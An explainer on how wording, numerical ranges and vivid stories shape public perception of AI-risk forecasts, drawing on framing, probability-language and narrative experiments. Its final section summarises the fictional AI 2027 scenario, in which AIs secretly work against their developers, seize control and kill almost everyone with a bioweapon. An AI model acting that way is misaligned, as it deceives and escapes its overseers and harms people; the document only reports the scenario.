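
Tversky and Kahneman treated framing effects as failures of rationality, and they have a strong case for some combinations of choices. In another 1981 problem, 150 people made two decisions together. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The 73% who made both choices got a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When the researchers showed the combined options to another group, everyone chose the better one.

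A response to only one frame is harder to fault. Someone may have no settled preference between saving 200 people for certain and taking a chance on saving everyone, and then neither answer is wrong. Many people also stand by their responses. McKenzie and colleagues asked whether a patient should let a doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick" influence a treatment decision. Just over half said this would be in the patient's interest, and reading arguments for or against it made no significant difference.

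A reader who sees a forecast of a "10% chance of losing control" may conclude that the danger is higher than the writer expected. That inference is sound if the writer chose the loss frame for that reason, but it misleads the reader if an editor chose the frame to shorten a headline. Readers usually can't tell why a forecast was worded as it was, so it seems unfair to blame them for the error.

### "90% keep control" and "10% lose it"

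Nobody seems to have run an equivalency experiment on readers of AI forecasts, so applying these results to AI is an inference. Recent experiments with language models do not provide that evidence. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compares the advice that models gave after reading phrases such as "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding". *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) includes human participants, but they read about a disease outbreak only in gain wording and a wildfire only in loss wording, so the topic could explain any difference between the frames.

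Readers of a single forecast about control of AI are judging a risk rather than choosing between options, so attribute framing is the closest match. Readers of "a 10% chance that people lose control of AI" would probably rate the danger as more serious than readers of "a 90% chance that people keep control of AI". The size of this effect is unknown, but it might be fairly large, because most people don't know what level of AI risk is normal and, like the basketball novices, may take their baseline from the sentence. The effect might also depend on the source. If Ghasemi and colleagues' result carries over, people who distrust AI companies would find a company's "90%" less reassuring than the same figure from someone they trust.

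In the disease problem, saving people counts as a gain because the story starts by saying that 600 will die. Many readers of AI forecasts have never doubted that people will stay in control of AI, so a 90% chance of keeping control worries them because it is less than certain. The gain frame could therefore alarm some of the people it was meant to calm. Testing this would require a control group that reads no forecast.

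Stating both probabilities, as in "a 10% chance that people lose control of AI and a 90% chance that they keep it", should reduce the effect of gain and loss wording. The 10-point gap that remained in DeKay's results is a reason to doubt that it would remove the effect entirely.

### Which policy counts as the sure option

When a text compares policies, loss wording can make either caution or risk-taking more popular. Suppose a government expects AI to eliminate 600,000 jobs. Restrictions on automation would certainly save 200,000 of them, while an untested retraining scheme has a one-third chance of saving all 600,000 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. If people respond as they do to the disease problem, saying that 400,000 jobs will certainly be lost under the restrictions, rather than that 200,000 will be saved, would move support towards the retraining scheme.

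Now suppose retraining is certain to save 200,000 jobs, while the restrictions might not survive a court challenge, so they have a one-third chance of saving every job and a two-thirds chance of saving none. The same loss wording would move support towards the restrictions. Loss wording raises support for whichever policy is presented as the gamble, even if that policy is the stricter one.

A pause in AI development could be worded as either a loss or a gain. An opponent might say that a pause would certainly mean losing years of medical progress, while continuing brings only a 10% chance of losing control. This makes the pause a sure loss, which people tend to avoid. A supporter might say that a pause would certainly keep people in control, while continuing gives only a 90% chance of that, which makes the pause the kind of sure gain people tend to like. Both writers assume they know for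 certain what a pause would do, and readers should probably question that assumption before worrying about the wording.

The low probability makes prediction even harder. When the choice is between a sure loss of 60 lives and a 10% chance of losing 600, the value function alone favours the gamble, which has a value of −63 compared with −83 for the sure loss. But under the 1992 estimates, a 10% chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.17, which lowers the gamble's value to about −107 and makes the sure loss preferable. When the choice is worded as gains, saving 540 people for certain is worth 254 and a 90% chance of saving 600 is worth 198, so the sure option is preferable again. Prospect theory with these parameters therefore predicts caution under both wordings.

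In the 1992 experiment, the students avoided risk in 80% of their choices about losses with a probability of 10% or less. But Kühberger reports that a meta-analysis of framing problems found no reversal of the usual effect at low probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman also limited their prediction about small probabilities to outcomes that are not extreme, and losing control of AI would surely be extreme. It would be unwise to assume that a loss-framed forecast of 10% will make readers favour either policy.

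Describing a precaution as complete protection may have a more predictable effect. Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it more attractive when it was described as fully protecting against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working in half of cases. People could respond similarly to AI safeguards. If theft is one of two equally likely ways of losing control of AI, and the total risk is 10%, a safeguard that prevents theft leaves a 5% risk. Saying that it "eliminates the risk of AI theft" may well sound better than saying that it "halves the risk of losing control".

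## Probabilities in words and numbers

A writer can avoid choosing between "a 10% chance of losing control" of AI and "a 90% chance of keeping it" by calling loss of control "unlikely". Readers then have to guess which probability the writer meant. Most evidence on these guesses comes from intelligence analysis and climate science.

### A serious possibility

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts concluded that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that a senior State Department official then asked what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent, who sat on the board that worked on the text, answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

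Kent then asked the other board members the same question. They had all agreed to the wording, but one had meant a chance of about 20%, another about 80%, and the rest something in between. For months, they may have been approving sentences that they each understood differently.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table of approved phrases. They started with 11 and soon decided the distinctions were too fine for their evidence. The final version had five: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility".

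The table gives odd results when applied to AI. The 5% and 10% medians for extinction in Grace's survey would both become "almost certainly not", a phrase few people would use for a 10% chance of catastrophe. The table has no phrase for the 16.2% mean, which falls in a gap between "almost certainly not" and "probably not".

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought the project was misguided. One told him he was trying to give language a "bogus precision". Kent admitted that many readers are probably poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

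### How readers interpret the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has gone further than Kent managed to. Its authors use a fixed scale of likelihood terms and include it in their reports.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability terms as intended. They showed 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had intended. Some people saw only the sentences, others could also open the IPCC's table defining the terms at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

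| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median reading without a range in the sentence | Median reading with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers tended to interpret the extreme terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. They misread "very unlikely" the most, with a median estimate more than three times the IPCC's upper limit and no lower than their median for "unlikely".

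Access to the table helped only a little. Printing a range in the sentence helped more, and cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%. That share is still high, given that readers could see the range.

The pull towards 50% may partly reflect simple error, since someone who misjudges a phrase that means "under 10%" has much more room to guess too high than too low. The researchers had also rewritten four of the sentences to get enough low-probability terms, which made some of them hard to follow. One said it was very unlikely that heat waves and other extremes "will not continue to become more frequent". *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the data and found that negative wording made people's judgments worse.

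Clumsy sentences probably don't fully explain this pattern, since Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study that found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses across 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended, and printing numerical ranges beside the words brought their interpretations nearer to the official meanings.

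The IPCC may have chosen definitions that don't match ordinary speech. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) point out that official glossaries vary greatly and that few have been tested. They set new boundaries for four terms based on how Americans understood them, then checked these against British and Australian answers. They found that about 40% of answers fitted the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The new glossary is clearly better, but most readers would still misunderstand its terms without the numbers.

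On the IPCC's scale, the 5% median for AI extinction would be "very unlikely", which the typical reader in the 2009 experiment took to mean 33%. The figure for AI would probably differ, because earlier research cited by Budescu and colleagues found that people's interpretations also depend on how severe the event is. Still, a writer who replaces "5%" with "very unlikely" to avoid alarming people could easily make them think the forecast was higher.

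Many people now get summaries from AI systems, which do some of the translating between probability words and numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that most of the language models it tested convert words to numbers and back consistently, while a few do no better than chance.

### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

In a laboratory experiment, *Words or Numbers?* (2025) found that people made different decisions when probabilities were given in words rather than numbers, even if they had translated the words into the correct numbers. The differences appeared at medium and high likelihoods, so the choice between words and numbers may not affect decisions about a risk of 5%.

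At low likelihoods, the more relevant property is directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening or not happening. One test is to have people complete a sentence. People usually complete "There is a chance of a flood, because..." with reasons for a flood, such as heavy rain, and "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because..." with reasons against one.

Kent seems to have noticed the problem. A note with his table explained that if analysts wrote that Castro was "unlikely" to try to shoot down an American spy plane, they meant there was about a 25% chance he would.

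*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight preregistered experiments on directionality, with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents read either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". The two groups gave similar average probabilities, 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". But when asked to complete a sentence, 97% of the "unlikely" group chose a reason the event might not happen, compared with 20% of the other group.

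The same people then looked at a bar chart of sea-level projections from 200 climate models, which ranged from 50 to 90 centimetres. They picked a value to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise..." In the "unlikely" group, 60% picked a value that no model had produced, compared with 11% in the "a small possibility" group. Most people could read the chart, and those who answered every question about it correctly were just as likely as the others to pick an extreme value.

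A rise that no model predicts is unlikely, so people who pick an extreme value are using the word correctly. But their choice suggests that they expect "unlikely" to refer to outcomes outside the range of forecasts. If a forecaster who sees a 20% chance that AI eliminates a third of jobs calls this "unlikely", some readers may assume that no serious forecast predicts losses that large.

"Unlikely" also made a scientist seem to disagree with others. When a scientist in an imagined televised discussion called a 3°C temperature rise "unlikely", 48% of people thought the scientist disagreed with the other scientists and 22% thought the scientist agreed. For "a small possibility", the figures were almost exactly reversed. This inference has some basis in how people talk. Juanchich and colleagues cite earlier research in which people more often called a 30% probability "unlikely" if somebody had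 just said 50%, and "a chance" if somebody had just said 10%.

A further experiment compared four wordings of one forecast, all attributed to the IPCC, in a sample of 802 people.

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Said it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C | Own concern (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
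| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The numerical range had a similar effect to "a small probability", so numbers also direct readers' attention toward or away from an outcome. "A 5% chance of extinction" probably draws more attention to extinction than "extinction is unlikely" does.

Yet concern was practically the same in all four groups. The researchers had expected a difference, and one participant suggested that the negative wording could be alarming because it sounded like denial. Their next experiment did find an effect on "concerns", but it asked instead how much concern the statement was *meant* to cause. So the evidence that "unlikely" makes readers less worried is weak. The evidence about behaviour is a little stronger, since Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier computer game in which players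 evacuated less often when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability".

The effect on perceived agreement also depends on what readers already believe. When a newspaper headline called a 2°C rise in Australia "unlikely", people thought far fewer scientists would agree than when it called the rise "a small possibility" (d = 1.17). For a drop in rainfall in Africa, the difference was much smaller (d = 0.21). In the last experiment, the wording affected perceived agreement for a temperature rise that people already expected to be exceeded, but made no significant difference for a higher one. Some participants may have thought that "unlikely" was wrong and that scientists would think so too.

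If this carries over to AI, calling a catastrophe "unlikely" would sound most contentious to readers who already expect one. Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases for low-probability events supported by evidence, and consider "unlikely" fine for claims people can safely ignore. Readers can therefore infer something from the wording about whether the writer takes the danger seriously, which is hard to avoid even in a text meant to be neutral.

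### What 10% can mean

Numbers don't have to be translated into probabilities as words do, but two forecasters can mean very different things by the same number. People in AI often state their p(doom), an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can cover human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating the probability.

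Readers of a drug leaflet can assume that a 10% risk of a side effect comes from counting patients. There are no past cases of advanced AI to count in the same way, so a forecaster's 10% chance of catastrophe is a personal judgment. It is based on theoretical arguments and guesses about how technology and politics will develop, and it may mostly reflect how little the forecaster knows. A reader used to medical risks or weather forecasts could easily mistake it for a measured risk.

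*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. What is the chance of rolling a star?

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one of them has a star. The evidence then supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If you assume that the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. All three answers are reasonable, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much you don't know.

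Lohn applies this to forecasters by dividing their view into three shares that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and probability is C / (C + N). Here is how two hypothetical forecasters could both arrive at 10%:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
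| Forecaster with full information | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecaster with little information | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1% | 91% | 10% |

Two forecasters may both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, one with good reasons to think that it will probably not happen and the other with hardly any evidence either way. A news story would report both forecasts as "10%", but a policymaker might want to respond to them quite differently, perhaps by paying for research in one case and for precautions in the other.

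Lohn's formula for probability leaves out the unknown share, which amounts to assuming that the unknown evidence would look like the known evidence. Someone could instead split the unknown share evenly between the two outcomes. The chance of a star would then be 5/12 instead of 1/3, and the poorly informed forecaster would report a p(doom) of 46%. Published estimates may disagree partly because forecasters treat their own ignorance differently.

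### Arguing with 500 people

Readers often have their own estimate of AI risk before they see an expert's. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read a short argument for AI risk, and then estimated again.

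The starting estimates in the polls were fairly high, with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. They were lower when people chose from buttons showing ranges, perhaps because seeing "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers seem more acceptable. Like the gap between percentages and odds, this suggests that many people have no fixed number in mind.

In the main poll, about 65% of people gave the same estimate after seeing the arguments, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered theirs. The average increase was about 1.3 percentage points. Counterarguments seemed to have more effect. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused the drop, because estimates rose overall in rounds without them, but it did not randomly assign people to see them.

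One of the eleven arguments was a control that only said AI might contribute a lot to music. As expected for a control, it was the third worst at raising estimates, but people also rated it the third most compelling. The reason is unclear. Some people may have rated how well the argument was written, or not read it closely.

The argument that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", did worst and apparently lowered estimates. A commenter under the post suggests that 5% was below many readers' own estimates and pulled them down. This is plausible, since the median estimate was 11%, but nobody has tested it. If the 500 people were split evenly, only about 45 saw each argument, so a handful of people could have changed the ranking. The 5% also referred only to extinction, while the poll's question included substantial disempowerment, so a reader could accept the expert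 figure and still consistently answer 11%.

If the commenter is right, a forecast that experts intend as a warning could reassure the public. The effect might be stronger in an audience like the one Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard, whose median estimate was 50% before the event began. People there who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most, which suggests that many initial estimates were loosely held. To find out whether an expert's estimate of 5% alarms or reassures people, researchers could show randomly chosen groups the same argument with 1%, 5%, 20% or no figure.

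### Ranges and hedges

A forecaster who is unsure about a probability can give a range, such as "between 1% and 20%", or add a verbal hedge, such as "this estimate is very uncertain". Many scientists and journalists worry that either will make the public trust them less.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one version, people read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other texts used figures for tigers in India, global temperature and migration. The pooled effects, compared with giving no uncertainty, were:

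| What readers judged | Numerical range | Verbal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number is | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | About zero | −0.21 |

The hedge lowered trust in the number considerably more than the range did. That drop may be reasonable, since people ought to rely less on a figure they know is uncertain. The loss of trust in the source is harder to justify, because the source was only being honest.

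Readers did not interpret single words such as "estimated" and "around" as expressions of uncertainty, so writers who use them as caveats are probably not conveying any.

The results were broadly similar outside the laboratory. In an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers, adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a reported unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19) but did not significantly affect trust in the number or the statisticians.

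*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) extended this research from facts about the past or present to forecasts. The researchers told some of their 2,309 UK participants that COVID-19 was expected to kill about 591 people a day in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly reduce trust in the number or in the people who produced it. The verbal hedge again lowered trust in the number, but this time did not affect trust in the source.

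However, people who saw the range of 371 to 1,081 may have trusted the forecast just as much as people who saw only 591 because they paid no attention to the range. They did not rate the forecast as any more uncertain than the other group did. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the width of their ranges, that also made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. But Budescu and colleagues found that readers of IPCC sentences gave narrower answers when the printed ranges were narrower, so people can respond to width, at least when asked to work out what the author meant.

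The evidence is thinner still for p(doom). AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* notes that the 2020 research did not test statements of probability for beliefs. The closest case is probably another experiment by Kerr and colleagues, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, which put a range of 10% to 34% around the share of older COVID-19 patients who need hospital care. Trust in the number fell slightly, and trust in the source did not change significantly. But that share came from patient data, and the range was narrow compared with those for AI. In one study that Lohn cites, a range covering the groups of forecasters would run from 0.1% to 25%. Readers might reasonably conclude from such a range that nobody knows the probability, which would be close to the truth.

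### More than a single p(doom)

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, that it won't.

The answers would help show where forecasters disagree. The 0.1% and 25% above came from groups of sceptical and concerned forecasters, respectively. Lohn shows that both groups could, in principle, see the same amount of evidence for catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they see against it and how much they think is unknown. They probably disagreed about the evidence for it too. The concerned group found it important that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. A policymaker who saw only the two probabilities couldn't tell which kind of disagreement this was.

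Dropping the number, on the grounds that any p(doom) is false precision, would bring back the problem Kent found in 1951. Experts could all sign a statement that AI catastrophe is "a real possibility" while meaning anything from 1% to 80%, and readers couldn't tell. When nobody can estimate an event's odds, Kent wanted analysts to say only that it is "possible". But he acknowledged that in ordinary speech "possible" often means a low probability, so readers might well infer reassuringly low odds that the writer never intended.

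It seems better to keep the number and add to it, though Lohn's method has its own problems. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that catastrophe will happen. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is confidence that it won't happen, a standard rule for combining evidence gives about 4%. Another accepted rule, applied to the same views, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming and adds that experts may be worse at estimating Belief and Plausibility because they have had less practice.

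The extra numbers could also frighten people for the wrong reason. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) attributes much of the resulting alarm to people confusing whether something can cause cancer with how much it raises the risk. Plausibility could cause the same confusion. The poorly informed forecaster in the earlier example gave catastrophe a probability of 10% and a Plausibility of 91%. A headline that called it "91% plausible" would probably make many readers think catastrophe was almost certain.

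## Vivid detail and story form

"A 10% chance that people lose control of AI" gives readers very little to picture. A writer could instead describe the company that builds the AI, the warning signs its staff ignore and the day the AI takes over. This detail can make readers more concerned and, separately, make the events seem more likely. Greater concern alone doesn't mean the story has misled anyone. But if the story contains no new evidence and readers raise their estimate from 10% to 30%, the detail has misled them.

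### Do vivid stories raise concern?

Psychologists have had trouble showing that vivid writing persuades people better than plain writing. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory research in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982) and found that concrete language, pictures and video usually made little difference to people's judgments. The main exception was the case history of one person, which tended to influence people more than statistics did. In *The Vividness Effect* (1988), Collins, Taylor and colleagues found that people expected colourful messages to persuade others, even though such messages changed their own attitudes no more than plain ones did. Writers may therefore overestimate how much vivid writing will persuade their readers.

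Stories have a somewhat better record of persuading people. *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found that stories moved beliefs and attitudes towards their message by a little over a third of a standard deviation. The average effect seems to be smaller in health communication. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) estimated it at roughly 0.13 standard deviations and found no reliable effect for stories in print.

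The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to do more for one known person than for people who appear only as a number. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 and invited them to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. People who read both gave only $1.43. But Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023) and found no effect.

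The identifiable victim effect, where it occurs, may come less from vividness than from the share of the at-risk group that the victims make up. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, considered four possible causes and found the most support for this one. A single known victim is the whole group at risk, whereas a hundred statistical victims may be a tiny share of a large population. If so, the lack of a named victim might weaken a forecast of human extinction less than a forecast about fraud, since extinction affects everyone.

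The closest experiment on AI is *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, in which Tabi Ward and colleagues asked 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia to read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Concern rose after people read either version, but significantly more among those who read about a victim.

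Readers also rated the victim stories as more vivid. In a mediation analysis, which estimates statistically how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, vividness accounted for the extra concern. However, the researchers did not vary vividness separately from the victim, so sympathy or something else about the stories could be responsible.

Most of the stories came from news reports and concerned harms that had already happened. The exception was a hypothetical story about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, which readers found the most compelling. This suggests that a story about a future harm can be compelling if it has a victim. But a nerve agent attack is much easier to picture than a gradual loss of control over AI. Ward and colleagues also measured concern, so their results don't show whether readers came to think the harms were more probable.

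Personalizing a story may affect readers more than making it vivid. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which some participants spent about six minutes writing a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In the first experiment, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, it was about a day disrupted by a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants read an expert-written story on the same general issue, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

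The differences in favour of the personalised stories, in standard deviations, were:

| Compared with | How close the science issue felt | How close the satellite issue felt | Support for science funding | Support for satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Subtracting one row from the other gives a rough estimate of the ordinary stories' effect. Compared with unrelated writing, they made the issues feel closer by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations but hardly changed support for the policies. For science funding, readers of the expert-written story were, if anything, slightly less supportive than people who had written about celebrities.

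The comparison with the expert-written stories does not isolate the effect of personalisation, because the events in the stories also differed. The expert-written story about science described a girl whose cancer was cured, not a long wait for an appointment. Ashkinaze and colleagues also changed their policy questions between the two experiments, so the larger effect for satellites may partly reflect better measurement.

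*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that stories of AI extinction fail to engage the public partly because readers can't connect them to their own lives. The results on closeness fit this argument, though neither topic was AI. They also suggest that making a danger feel close doesn't reliably lead readers to support any particular policy.

### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

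People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them. Presumably they found it easier to think of words that start with K than words with K as the third letter.

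Picturing an event seems to have a similar effect. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked people shortly before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory then gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates.

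How easily people can picture an event also affects how likely they think it is. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students that a fictional disease was spreading on campus. Some read that it caused familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle aches, and others that it caused unfamiliar ones such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while imagining the unfamiliar ones made them think it was less likely.

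If this carries over to AI, a vague reference to AI takeover could make it seem less likely to readers because they struggle to imagine it. A well-told story could make it seem more likely, and in both cases the change would not be based on evidence about the actual danger.

Detail can also lead people into the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), is Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares deeply about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

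Critics have objected that some people take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) found that far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. The objection is weaker against another experiment in the 1983 paper, in which each person saw only one description. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of an event in the following year. For one group the event was a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the US and the Soviet Union, and for the other it was a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

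The invasion and suspension together are a special case of the suspension, so they have to be less likely than the suspension alone. But the invasion gives a reason for the suspension, which probably made the combination easier to believe. A story about AI does this repeatedly, because each event explains the next.

### Five likely steps

Suppose a story about AI has five steps. AI automates programming. It then automates AI research. The resulting systems acquire goals that nobody intended, their developers miss the warning signs, and the systems seize control. Suppose also that each step has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is then

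0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A reader who finds every step convincing may feel that the ending is about 80% likely, when the story has only a one in three chance of coming true. The probability falls further as the story gets longer:

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

But 33% is only the chance that AI seizes control in this particular way. Adding detail to a story makes the story less likely without making its ending any less likely, so the total chance of AI seizing control can be higher. If a separate, independent route has a 20% chance, the probability that at least one of the two happens is 1 − (0.67 × 0.80), or about 46%. Ten independent routes with a 3% chance each would give a total of about 26%, even though a sceptic could truthfully call every one of them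 far-fetched.

People tend to neglect possibilities that a text leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. A detailed story of AI takeover could therefore make readers overestimate the route it describes and underestimate the others. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) does mention that experts worry about two broad paths to extinction.

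### What *AI 2027* says it is

The best-known detailed story about AI's future is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. China steals one of the company's AI models in early 2027, as AIs come close to automating programming. The AIs then speed up their own development, and by December they far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task. Before then, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is working against them, a whistleblower leaks their memo about it to the New York Times, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down.

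The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, people hand more and more control to the AIs, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI. The switch works, though the company has only a few months to check that it has.

The authors call the scenario their "best guess" and say they aimed for "predictive accuracy" rather than making a recommendation. They also call it "one of many possible futures". Both descriptions can be true, since the most likely of many detailed stories can still be very unlikely. But readers could easily take "best guess" to mean "what will probably happen".

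In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his coauthors tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as whether AIs would be misaligned (have goals their developers didn't intend) and how far governments would get involved. They then had to fill in many details they considered unlikely. He recalled putting the chance that AIs would acquire the specific goals in the scenario at perhaps 10% or 20%.

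Human extinction is one of the details they were unsure about. Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AIs would kill everyone at less than 50%, and said many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. So even someone who agreed with them about everything up to the takeover would put the chance of extinction at about 50%.

Choosing the most likely event at each point would have made the story unrealistically calm. Lifland gives the example of a very surprising type of event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always picks the likelier option will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have included too few strange events, although critics would have singled out any particular one for criticism.

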